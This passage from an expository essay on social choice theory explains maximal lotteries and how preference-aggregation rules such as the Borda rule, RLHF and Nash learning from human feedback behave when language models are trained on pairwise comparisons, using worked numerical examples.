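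Some of this stability remains after the draw. A maximal lottery ties with every alternative it can produce, as in the earlier cycles. So after drawing *a*, the group is indifferent between keeping *a* and drawing again. Only a vote that offers *c* and excludes the lottery can overturn the result.

Voters who think ahead may not even support *c*. *Stability of Decision Systems* (1980) considers an outcome stable if no majority wants to change it once people take into account what might happen next. Person 3 ranks *c* over *a* over *b*. If *c* replaced *a*, persons 1 and 2 could then replace *c* with *b*, person 3's worst outcome, so a cautious person 3 would leave *a* in place. But person 3 would do the same if the group had chosen *a* without a lottery, so a group of such voters would need the lottery only for fairness.

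For other groups, the reply depends on whether they can commit to a lottery's result. Carrying out an irreversible decision, such as where to build a dam, commits the group to it. If a decision is easy to reverse, the group may not need a lottery, because it can divide its time among the alternatives. The objection is most serious for decisions in between, such as electing a president for four years, where people have time to regret the result and a chance to challenge it.

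### Time: decisions that recur

Time can be shared only if the decision recurs and the group can switch easily between alternatives. People must also care only about how much time each alternative gets, not the order. A person with PC preferences then compares a random day under one schedule with a random day under another.

A group could work out a maximal lottery and follow a fixed rota with the same shares. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, published in *Theoretical Economics* in 2024, Brandl and Brandt describe a way to approach these shares without anyone having to calculate them or collect people's rankings:

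1. Fill an urn with balls and label each with an alternative. Any initial distribution will do.
2. In each round, a randomly chosen person draws two balls and picks the alternative they prefer. This is the group's decision for the round.
3. That person relabels the losing ball with the winning alternative and returns both balls to the urn.
4. Occasionally, with a small probability *r*, someone instead draws a single ball and relabels it with a random alternative.

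With *d* alternatives, the expected change in the share *p*(*a*) of balls labelled *a* is proportional to

2(1 − *r*) *p*(*a*) *m*(*a*) + *r*(1/*d* − *p*(*a*)),

where *m*(*a*) is the expected majority margin of *a* over a ball from the urn, as a fraction of all voters. The first term makes an alternative more common if it tends to beat what is in the urn. In Condorcet's example, suppose half the balls say *a*, a quarter *b* and a quarter *c*. Then *m* is 0 for *a*, −1/12 for *b* and 1/12 for *c*. Since *c* beats *a*, it spreads, which later helps *b*, which beats *c*. With only the first three steps, the shares would go round the equal mixture until, by chance, two of the alternatives had disappeared for good. Random relabelling brings lost alternatives back, and the second term of the formula pulls the shares inward.

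Brandl and Brandt's convergence theorem lets us choose how close the urn should be to a maximal lottery and in what proportion of rounds, for example within one percentage point in 99 per cent of them. If *r* is small enough, and the urn is large enough for that *r*, the process meets this target in the long run with probability 1. The probability that it falls short after *n* rounds shrinks exponentially in *n*. The group's decisions then also occur with nearly the right frequencies. The urn must be large in relation to *r* because, if relabelling is too rare, nearly all the balls carry the same label most of the time.

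Each choice must come from one randomly chosen person. If the whole group voted on each pair, the size of the majorities would no longer matter, and in the budget example *A*, *B* and *C* would each get a third. If nobody relabelled any balls and the urn contained equal numbers of each kind, the winners' frequencies would be proportional to their Borda scores.

The process needs very little information from voters when there is a Condorcet winner. In a 1,000-round simulation with 900 voters, 50 balls and *r* = 0.02, at least 90 per cent of the balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds from round 177 onward. By round 177, only 160 of the 900 voters had answered a question. Voters can join, leave or change their minds at any time. Someone who cares only about the current round has no reason to lie, although someone who looks further ahead might.

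Cycles take much longer. Brandl and Brandt ran 500,000 rounds with 5,000 balls for Condorcet's profile, and ten million rounds with 50,000 balls for an example with four alternatives. At one decision a day, ten million rounds would take more than 27,000 years. These figures are not minimum requirements, and a group can run many rounds between decisions. But the urn is then mostly a slow way to do a computation, and its advantage over a rota is that nobody has to trust whoever draws one up.

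### Money: proposals that people can blend

Dividing money requires no random draw and no repetition, but it requires the strongest assumptions about people's preferences. Convexity implies that if someone likes two budgets equally, they like every mixture of the two just as much. Diminishing returns violate this, since a person may be indifferent between spending everything on schools and everything on hospitals but prefer an even split. So do projects that complement each other, like a bridge and the roads leading to it. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge both limits and describe convexity as somewhat restrictive for budgets.

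They also require the proposals to be affinely independent, so that no budget can be blended from the proposals in two different ways. Suppose one party proposes the average of *A* and *B*. A delegate with PC preferences who ranks this compromise below both *A* and *B* would prefer ½*A* + ½*B* to it, even though the two budgets are identical.

This condition limits the number of proposals. Budget shares add up to 100 per cent, so there can be at most as many affinely independent proposals as departments. Theorem 2 needs five possible alternatives, and therefore at least five departments, but the budget example has only four.

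Some other rules for dividing budgets assume that each person has an ideal budget and wants the result to be close to it. With two departments, the median works because there is only one share to choose. With three, taking the median separately for each department can fail. For example, if three delegates each want to give everything to a different department, all three medians are zero. One family of rules fixes this by adding imaginary delegates and raising their votes together until the medians add up to 100 per cent.

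If people only approve or disapprove of projects, each can value a budget by the share it gives to the projects they approve of. Suppose 60 people approve only of *a* and 40 only of *b*. Pairwise utilitarianism, which is approval voting in this case, gives everything to *a*. A rule that maximises the product of everyone's shares gives 60 per cent to *a* and 40 per cent to *b*. This rule violates convexity, because it ranks *a* alone and *b* alone equally but ranks any split above both. For public money, many people would rather give up convexity than leave 40 per cent of the group with nothing.

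### What survives under each assumption

In the table, "cyclic" means that collective preferences may contain cycles but must still be continuous, convex and symmetric. The last two rows assume a rich domain and at least five alternatives.

| Outcomes | Collective preference | IIA applies to | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indivisible | transitive | any two alternatives | dictatorships |
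| Indivisible | transitive only when strict | any two alternatives | oligarchies whose members each have a veto |
| Indivisible | free of cycles | any two alternatives | rules with individual vetoes if alternatives outnumber people; otherwise also supermajority rules |
| Divisible | transitive | any two outcomes | dictatorships for most economic preferences; majority rule for single-peaked preferences in one dimension |
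| Divisible | cyclic | all mixtures of any given alternatives | pairwise utilitarianism, if the rule is anonymous and people have PC preferences |
| Divisible | cyclic | every convex set of mixtures | no anonymous rule |

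## 2023 to 2026: training language models on pairwise preferences

Language models fit one assumption of the theorems more easily than public budgets do, because their outcomes are already lotteries. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one. The responses are the alternatives, and the model is a lottery over them. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many, though the number is enormous. The model draws again each time someone sends the prompt, so the probabilities are also frequencies, and someone who dislikes one response may get a better one next time.

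A model trained only to imitate text is also a lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares it to a random dictatorship in which people who wrote more text are more likely to be chosen. The comparison is loose because people don't always write the response they would most like to read. Developers therefore usually then train the model on people's preferences.

### From comparisons to a Borda score

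The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each response a score *r*. It uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which says that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

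Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by one point wins 73 per cent of the time. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale that everyone shares. If people really disagree, fitting the scores is a way of aggregating their preferences, and with ideal data it ranks responses as the Borda rule does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose that we know the exact fraction *p*(*a*, *b*) of people who prefer *a* to *b*, that every pair counts equally, and that each response can have any score. If we raise *r*(*a*) slightly, the fit improves or worsens in proportion to

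Σ [*p*(*a*, *b*) − σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))], summing over all *b*.

At the best fit, this is zero for every *a*, so the total wins predicted for *a* equal its actual wins, which are its Borda score divided by the number of people. Let *f*(*t*) be the number of wins predicted for a response with score *t*, counting half a win against itself. This function is the same for all responses and increases with *t*, so a response with more actual wins has a higher score.

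Ernst Zermelo had already found the equation in 1929 while studying tournaments. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied the result to language models.

*Jackpot!* illustrates it with five people who rank three colours:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | red | green | blue |
| 3 | blue | red | green |

The Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red wins even though a majority ranks blue first. With green's score in the reward model set to 0, the best fit gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. These scores predict that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 per cent do. The prediction is wrong because three scores on one scale cannot match all three comparisons, and red does much better than blue against green. If green were not an option, blue would get the higher score.

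Actual training differs from this ideal in ways that change the rule. If some responses appear in more comparisons than others, wins against them count for more. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Arthur Copeland's voting rule. This rule would pick blue in the example, but all three colours would tie in a Condorcet cycle.

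Unlike the Borda rule, a reward model can violate Pareto optimality, because it is a single network that scores all responses and cannot set each score separately. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that if scores are a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, the best fit can rank one response above another that everyone prefers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a method that avoids scores. It uses a model that predicts what fraction of people would choose one response over another. A policy is a rule that gives a lottery over responses for each prompt. Nash learning trains the language model toward the policy with the best worst-case result when its responses are compared with those of any other policy.

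For one prompt, and with nothing holding the model back, this policy is a maximal lottery. To see why, let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the fraction of people who prefer *a* to *b*, plus half the fraction who are indifferent. The majority margin of *a* over *b*, as a fraction of all people, is then 2*P*(*a*, *b*) − 1. If we draw *a* from the lottery *p* and *b* from the lottery *q*, averaging gives

expected *P* = ½ + ½ × (expected majority margin of *p* over *q*).

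Any *p* that maximizes the worst-case value of the left side therefore also maximizes the worst-case expected margin, so it is an optimal strategy in Kreweras's game. No other policy's responses can win more than half of the comparisons against *p*.

Ties must count as half because any response ties with itself. Suppose there are only two responses and everyone prefers *a* to *b*. If ties counted as zero, every policy would have a worst case of 0, against an opponent that always gives *a*, so the method would not favour *a*. In practice, people usually have to choose one of the two responses. *Jackpot!* notes that this gives the right fractions if indifferent people choose at random.

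The game is too large to solve by linear programming when the alternatives are all possible texts, so developers use self-play. In one version, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the model generates several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average win rate against the others. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely, and the process repeats. Standard training also uses an average win rate as the reward, but in SPO the opponents change with the model. If red becomes common, the reward rises for any alternative that beats red. Brandl and Brandt's urn works in much the same way.

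### Three tests with colours

In *Jackpot!*, Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero, Marc Lanctot, Francesco Visin and Kate Larson tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked the model for its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. For each test, they made up a population and generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person and recording which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with SPO.

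| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| The five people above, with all three colours | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| The same five people, with only red and blue | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle | green, always | each colour about a third of the time |

The theory predicts these results. RLHF picks the Borda winner, changes its choice when green becomes available, and settles on an arbitrary colour when all three tie. SPO comes close to the maximal lottery in each case.

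The tests therefore show that both methods can reach their targets in a real network. They give little evidence about how the methods would compare in ordinary use, where a model handles prompts and responses that nobody has compared. SPO also had an easier task, because it looked up the win rates in the data while RLHF had to learn a reward model. SPO trained for 30 rounds, compared with 4 for RLHF. The experimenters also drew a tenth of each SPO training batch equally from the three colours, to keep any colour from disappearing.

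The test with an added colour is also limited in generality, because blue beats both other colours by a majority and adding green therefore cannot change the maximal lottery. An added option that completes a Condorcet cycle does change the lottery, so a model trained in this way can change its answers when new responses become available.

### What the theorems say about these methods

*Jackpot!* recommends maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting rule that meets the key requirements of Arrow's theorem. The two theorems of 2020 are narrower. They concern collective preferences over lotteries, and a maximal lottery is a best option under the only anonymous rule that their axioms allow. For rules that turn rankings directly into lotteries, the version of Arrow's axioms that includes regularity leads to random dictatorship instead. The 2016 theorem that singles out maximal lotteries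 uses different axioms.

The theorems also require everyone to have PC preferences, so each user must prefer whichever model is more likely to give them the better response, however bad its other responses are. Data on which response people preferred in each pair cannot show whether they judge models this way.

Pairwise comparison data suit pairwise utilitarianism well in one respect, because the rule depends only on majority margins. Developers can estimate these margins by asking each person to compare a single pair of responses, without collecting anyone's full ranking.

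### How much average utility can training lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge a training method by how satisfied its users are on average. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and that developers cannot observe these utilities. A user chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(η(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))), where η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Between responses worth 1 and 0, a user picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if η is 1, and 99 per cent if η is 5.

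The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any lottery could provide, divided by the average utility of the lottery that the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. With unlimited comparisons, maximal lotteries have a distortion of

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For η = 5 it is 2.53, so a maximal lottery always achieves at least 39 per cent of the best possible average utility. For the Borda rule, and hence for RLHF without other constraints, the distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the formula above.

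The proof for maximal lotteries takes only a few lines. Let *g*(*d*) = 2σ(η*d*) − 1 be a user's chance of picking the better of two responses minus their chance of picking the worse one, when the utilities differ by *d*. The curve of *g* starts at zero with slope η/2 and flattens as *d* grows. It therefore lies below the line with slope η/2 and above the straight line to its endpoint, whose slope is *g*(1). It follows that, for any utilities *u* and *v*,

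*g*(*u* − *v*) ≤ (η/2)*u* − *g*(1)*v*.

The maximal lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against the lottery with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over users and responses therefore shows that η/2 times the maximal lottery's average utility is at least *g*(1) times the highest average utility, and dividing gives the formula.

No method can do better if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose η is 5, and 2.5 per cent of users have a utility of 1 for a special response and 0 for all others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. Users' choices between any two responses then split almost exactly in half, and a small adjustment to the utilities makes the split exact. The special response has about two and a half times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so with many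 responses any method will almost certainly fail to pick it. Two or more comparisons from the same user might provide more information, but methods that use only margins would not benefit.

The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become more reliable, because unreliable choices contain information about stakes. In David Pearce's example, four children gain one toy each if a fifth dies. Suppose each of the four has utility 1 with the toy and 0.999 without it, the fifth has utility 0 if they die and nearly 1 if they live, and η is 5. The four are then almost equally likely to pick either option, and together add only 0.01 to the margin for the toys. The fifth adds nearly 1 to the other side, so the collective prefers saving the fifth. If everyone always chose what they preferred, as pairwise utilitarianism assumes, the toys would win by a margin of 3.

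This solution works only if mistakes are linked to utilities in the way the model assumes. Someone can be quite certain that 1,001 toys are more than 1,000 and still care very little about the difference. Their choices are then reliable even though the stakes are small, so the margins again don't show how much they care.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers rarely let training move a model as far as the preferences would take it. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, usually in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

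Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)),

where *p*₀ is the starting model's lottery and *p* the new one. The divergence is zero if the two are the same. If τ is the size of the penalty, RLHF makes the probability of each response proportional to *p*₀(*a*) e^(*r*(*a*)/τ).

With the colour scores above and equal starting probabilities, a penalty of 1 gives red 51 per cent, blue 38 and green 11. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 gives red more than 95 per cent. RLHF therefore also produces lotteries, but the probabilities depend on the penalty and the starting model, and blue is still less likely than red.

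In Nash learning, the penalty applies to both players, and the game has exactly one equilibrium, which is no longer a maximal lottery and can violate unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers *a* to *b*, but the starting model gives *a* with probability 1 per cent and *b* with probability 99 per cent. With a penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of *a* by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60 per cent. The model still gives *b*, which nobody prefers, 40 per cent of the time. The method therefore approaches satisfying Arrow's axioms only as the penalty shrinks.

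Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps the same welfare guarantee, measured by distortion, if we compare the trained model only with lotteries that are no further from the starting model than it is. Their proof works for any closed and convex set of lotteries, because the best lottery in the set is one of the opponents the trained model faces.

For RLHF, by contrast, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. In their example, most users love response *c*, mildly like *a* and dislike *b*, while a tiny minority likes only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, which usually wins. Because of the minority, *b* loses to *c* slightly less often than *a* does, so *b* gets a higher score than *a*. If the starting model almost never produces *c*, training can only shift probability between *a* and *b*, and it favours *b*, which almost nobody likes. This failure requires the compared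 responses to differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give. It is an open question whether RLHF can do so badly when the compared responses match the model's own.

### Copies and near-copies

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and how many end up in the data is largely accidental. Under the Borda rule, the number of versions can affect the result, as the second library design did. In the colour example, adding a second shade of green that everyone ranks next to the first increases red's lead over blue from 7–6 to 12–9.

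Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward models have this problem with near-copies. As a remedy, they propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so that responses in a crowded region count for less. In a test with answers to a single prompt and language models as judges, adding near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. The weights depend on how the distance between two texts is measured, which someone still has to decide.

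Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues state that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how close they are. For example, suppose half the people prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, so that every mixture of the two is maximal, including an equal one. Then add *b*′, a rewording of *b* that ties with *b* and beats *a* by a single vote. Any lottery that includes *a* loses to *b*′, so the probability of *a* must fall to zero.

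The voting theorem about clones does not rule this out, because it applies only if everyone ranks the copies next to each other, and here at least one person ranks *a* between *b* and *b*′. How much this matters depends on whether there was a tie. If the original maximal lottery was unique, a close enough copy can take over the probability of the original, but the total for the two hardly changes. This makes little difference to users, who may get one wording instead of another.

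The same issue arises when people rank language models, since a developer can enter several versions of one model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a variant of maximal lotteries that is robust to a range of possible comparison data. Its result does not change when someone adds models that are identical to an existing one or strictly worse, such as older versions.

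### Tests with real texts and ratings

*Jackpot!* also summarises two earlier comparisons on human-written summaries with preference labels. Munos and colleagues found that a model that predicts preferences between pairs agreed with human ratings more often than a reward model did, and that Nash learning produced better summaries than their RLHF baseline. Daniele Calandriello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a related method also did better than RLHF. Both groups used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries. The results are encouraging, but both groups measured success by wins in pairwise comparisons, which Nash learning optimises directly and RLHF only indirectly.

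Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured utility directly, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The learning methods received only one simulated comparison per person, and their lotteries had to stay fairly close to one that gives every option the same probability. Brodkey and colleagues calculated how the result compared with the best single lottery for each of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children. They did the same for six fixed answers to the question of why the sky is blue, rated by a language model playing sixteen personas. The table gives the average ratio for whichever group did worst, with 1 meaning no loss.

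| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Separate lotteries for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For the coffees, compared with an equal draw, Nash learning raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it for several groups, including the worst-off group. For the answers, Nash learning was clearly better than an equal draw, partly because two of the six answers were wrong and few personas liked them. The study did not train a language model, and neither the coffees nor the answers involve serious moral disagreement.

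The method in the last row avoids much of the loss by dropping the assumption that everyone must receive the same lottery. It combines the lotteries learned for all the groups a user belongs to, and in theory it achieves the best possible distortion for every group at once. This works for coffee or writing style, where one person's result need not affect anyone else. It does not help when people disagree about how a model should treat everyone, such as whether it should ever explain how to pick a lock, because they need a single answer.

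## Aggregating stakeholders' rankings of randomised AI behaviours

The following fictitious example, with invented numbers, applies the rules from earlier sections to a disagreement about how a model should treat everyone.

Suppose users often ask a model for a plan to fast for a week. The model could

- give the full plan (*A*);
- give the plan with medical warnings (*B*);
- decline and refer the user to a doctor (*C*).

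The developer asks 100 stakeholders, people with an interest in how the model behaves, to rank these options.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | *A* | *B* | *C* |
| 35 | *B* | *C* | *A* |
| 25 | *C* | *A* | *B* |

The last group thinks a model should stay out of medicine, but finds an answer full of warnings worse than a plain one.

*A* beats *B* by 65 to 35, *B* beats *C* by 75 to 25, and *C* beats *A* by 60 to 40, so the margins are 30, 50 and 20. When three alternatives form a cycle, each one's probability in the maximal lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two.

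| Rule | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Borda rule | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The Borda scores are 105 for *A*, 110 for *B* and 85 for *C*, so the Borda rule picks *B*, although 65 of the 100 people prefer *A* to *B*. The maximal lottery instead gives *B* the smallest probability, even though fewer people rank *B* last than rank *A* or *C* last.

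Suppose the developer drafts two clumsier versions of the referral, and everyone ranks both directly below *C*. *C* now has 285 points, *B* has 260 and *A* has 185, so the Borda rule switches to refusing. With only one extra version, *B* and *C* would tie. The maximal lottery stays the same. Each new version does as well as *C* against *A* and *B*, but everyone prefers *C* to it, so the lottery beats it by an expected margin of 30. Standard reward training, which approximates the Borda rule, could therefore make a model refuse more often just because the developer had sampled many refusals.

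In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) use 23 voters' rankings to show how much the outcome depends on the voting rule. Four voters rank the alternatives *ABC*, four *ACB*, nine *BCA*, four *CAB* and two *CBA*. Counting first choices elects *B*, the Borda rule elects *C*, and eliminating the alternative with the fewest first choices elects *A*. The maximal lottery selects *B* with probability 7/11, *A* with probability 3/11 and *C* with probability 1/11. Brandl and Brandt's theorem would determine which of these rules to use if its premises held.

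### Repeated requests and single decisions

A model that receives the question about fasting thousands of times a day can easily give the three responses in the right proportions. But a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If the model draws independently each time, 97 per cent of users who ask five times get the full plan at least once. For persistent users the lottery is then almost the same as always giving *A*, which 60 people like less than *C*. The developer could draw once for each user and keep to the result, though some users would open a second account. Other people would object that the model treats people in the same situation differently for no reason.

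A published rule is more like a one-off decision. If the developer picks one of the three behaviours at random and announces it as policy, a majority of stakeholders will want to replace it, so the developer must be able to commit to keeping it.

The result can also depend on whether people rank responses, rules for a kind of request, or whole policies. Suppose five people consider three kinds of request, and for each kind the model can answer plainly or add warnings. Two of the people always want plain answers. Each of the other three wants a plain answer for one kind, different for each person, and warnings for the other two. For every kind of request, three of the five prefer plain answers. But if they vote on whole policies, and each person prefers the policy that matches their wishes for more kinds of request, always adding warnings beats always answering plainly by 3 to 2. The axioms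 can apply at either level, so the developer can't use them to choose which vote to hold.

Theorem 2 requires at least five conceivable behaviours, so it doesn't apply if *A*, *B* and *C* are the only ones. This is a minor obstacle for a language model, which could also ask a question first or suggest a shorter fast.

### Would the stakeholders have PC preferences?

If the 40 people who rank *A* first have PC preferences, as the theorem requires, they prefer the maximal lottery to getting *B* for certain, because the lottery gives them something better than *B* half the time and something worse 30 per cent of the time.

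These 40 people might see warnings as only a slight nuisance. Suppose they give *B* a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while everyone else's second choice is halfway between their first and last. Then *B* has an average utility of 0.71 across all 100 people, and the maximal lottery has 0.53. If the same 40 people hate warnings and give *B* a utility of 0.1, *B*'s average falls to 0.39 and the lottery's to 0.47, while *A* has 0.53. The rankings are the same in both cases, and so are the choices of all three rules.

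A developer could collect more information. Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions, and response times may also indicate how much people care. But by Theorem 1, an anonymous rule that used this information would have to violate one of Arrow's axioms, most plausibly IIA.

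### Who counts as a stakeholder

Anonymity requires treating everyone on the panel equally but doesn't determine who belongs on it. Users of the model, their families and the doctors who treat people after failed fasts all have some claim to a place.

Suppose the developer adds 20 doctors, who all rank *B* over *C* over *A*. The maximal lottery changes to 58 per cent *A*, 33 per cent *B* and 8 per cent *C*. The full plan, *A*, becomes more likely even though the doctors all rank it last, because its share depends on *B*'s margin over *C*, which they increase. By the rule's own measure, the doctors neither gain nor lose: if one outcome is drawn from each lottery, the new lottery's outcome is exactly as likely to be better for them as worse.

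With 29 such doctors, *A*'s share reaches 61 per cent. With 31, *B* beats *A* by 66 to 65, and *B*'s share jumps to 100 per cent. Two people can therefore decide whether the model gives the full plan in most cases or never. The Borda rule is steadier here because it chooses *B* with or without the doctors, but its choice can also change abruptly when scores are close. A developer who uses either rule should check how the result changes with slightly different panels.

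### When one behaviour is dangerous

Suppose one in every 10,000 people who receive the full plan ends up in hospital. If a million people ask each month, the maximal lottery gives the plan to 500,000 of them, and 50 end up in hospital. If the risk were a hundred times greater and people still ranked the options the same way, the lottery would stay the same and 5,000 would end up in hospital. Some people would presumably change their ranking if they knew of the greater risk, but the 35 who already rank *A* last have no way to object more strongly.

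One remedy is to rule out *A* before anyone votes. *B* then beats *C* by 75 to 25 and gets a share of 100 per cent. This respects IIA, since neither the individual preferences between *B* and *C* nor the collective one has changed. But the model now never refuses, where it used to refuse 30 per cent of the time. If the warnings do little to protect users, the new behaviour may not be much safer.

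Because the majorities form a cycle, the decision about what to exclude also determines what wins:

| Excluded behaviour | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | *B* | 75 to 25 |
| *B* | *C* | 60 who prefer it to *A*, against 40 |
| *C* | *A* | 65 to 35 |

A safety team that can exclude one behaviour can get any result it wants. It needs reasons for the exclusion that don't depend on which of the remaining behaviours it prefers.

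OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a real process of this kind, with the safety review at the end. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank model responses, and used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Its staff then reviewed the proposals, considering risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. They adopted some and set others aside. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation, for example ranking erotic content without having to consider children's safety.

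Reviewing afterwards lets the company learn what people want even where it won't comply. But if a review rejects the winner, the group has to choose again from the remaining options, and in a cycle the original runner-up may not be the new winner. For example, if the review excludes *B*, the Borda rule's second choice is *A*, but a new vote between *A* and *C* would choose *C*.

### What published rankings show

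OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the figure does not purely measure agreement with the Spec. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

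High agreement with one ranking limits how often cycles can occur, but an average of 80 per cent doesn't rule them out. If three responses form a majority cycle, no single ranking of them can match more than two-thirds of people's pairwise choices. In the fasting example, the best ranking, *A* over *B* over *C*, matches 60 per cent. With a fourth response that everyone likes least, the limit rises to five-sixths, or 83 per cent.

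*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, released data on 986 of these prompts. Participants ranked responses, rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and could write their own criteria. In a new study with 982 people and new responses to 140 prompts, scores based on these criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two responses a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's overall ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs.

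Hitzig and colleagues obtained the crowd's ranking by averaging each response's position in people's rankings. This is the Borda rule, which never produces a cycle. In the fasting example it would rank *B* over *A* over *C*, without showing that most people prefer *A* to *B*. The individual rankings would show this, but an average of only about 17 people worked on each prompt. In random samples of 17 people from a large population with the same split as the fasting panel, *A* would beat *C* about one time in five, even though 60 per cent of the population prefers *C* to *A*. If the other two majorities matched the population's, the cycle would disappear and *A* would get a share of 100 per cent instead of 50. Estimates of maximal lotteries from small panels can therefore be far off when a margin is narrow.

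Small panels also make disagreement hard to measure. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average size of the majority in several datasets of pairwise choices. The last column of the table shows roughly what that average would be if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin.

| Dataset | People per pair | Average majority | Coin tosses |
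|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 72% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | 65% |

Only the last dataset, of summaries of online posts, shows clear agreement by this measure. The other two figures don't mean that people answered at random, since three or four people often produce a lopsided vote even when the population is evenly split. MultiPref's average is lower than coin tosses would give, so the treatment of ties or the choice of pairs probably affects it too.

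*Community Alignment*, a dataset from Meta, is much larger, with about 200,000 comparisons in several languages from more than 3,000 people. Several people responded to the same prompts, which makes it suitable for estimating margins. Measurements of how often majority cycles occur in any of these datasets are hard to find, although anyone could calculate a rate from rankings that OpenAI has released.

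*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a certain model of how preferences arise, any three responses form a cycle with at least some fixed probability. Separate groups of three are independent in this model, so a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. For example, if three people rank responses completely at random, three given responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or 5.6 per cent. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one of these groups forms a cycle is 44 per cent. With 300 responses, and so 100 groups, the chance exceeds 99 per cent.

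These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because people don't rank responses at random, and a cycle among bad responses is harmless if one good response beats them all.

### Policies as alternatives

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) let people compare whole policies for a system that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. Each person has a reward for every action in every situation and prefers the policy with the higher expected return. Adding up the rewards would make the result depend on the arbitrary scale of each person's rewards.

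One aggregation method uses only each person's ranking of policies. Since there are infinitely many randomised policies, the method represents each one by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies form a convex set, and a policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the set's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

For the question about fasting, the set is the triangle of lotteries over *A*, *B* and *C*. If everyone's second choice has a utility halfway between those of their first and last choices, the people who rank *A* first prefer the maximal lottery to 68 per cent of all lotteries. Those who rank *C* first prefer it to 60 per cent, and those who rank *B* first prefer it to only 25 per cent.

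Quantile fairness, one of the rules Alamdari and colleagues study, makes the lowest of these percentages as high as possible. Here it chooses the equal lottery, which everyone prefers to half of the other lotteries. The researchers prove that some policy always gives everyone at least 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent. But the rule does not depend on how many people hold each ranking, so it would still choose the equal lottery if 98 people ranked *A* first and the other two groups had one member each.

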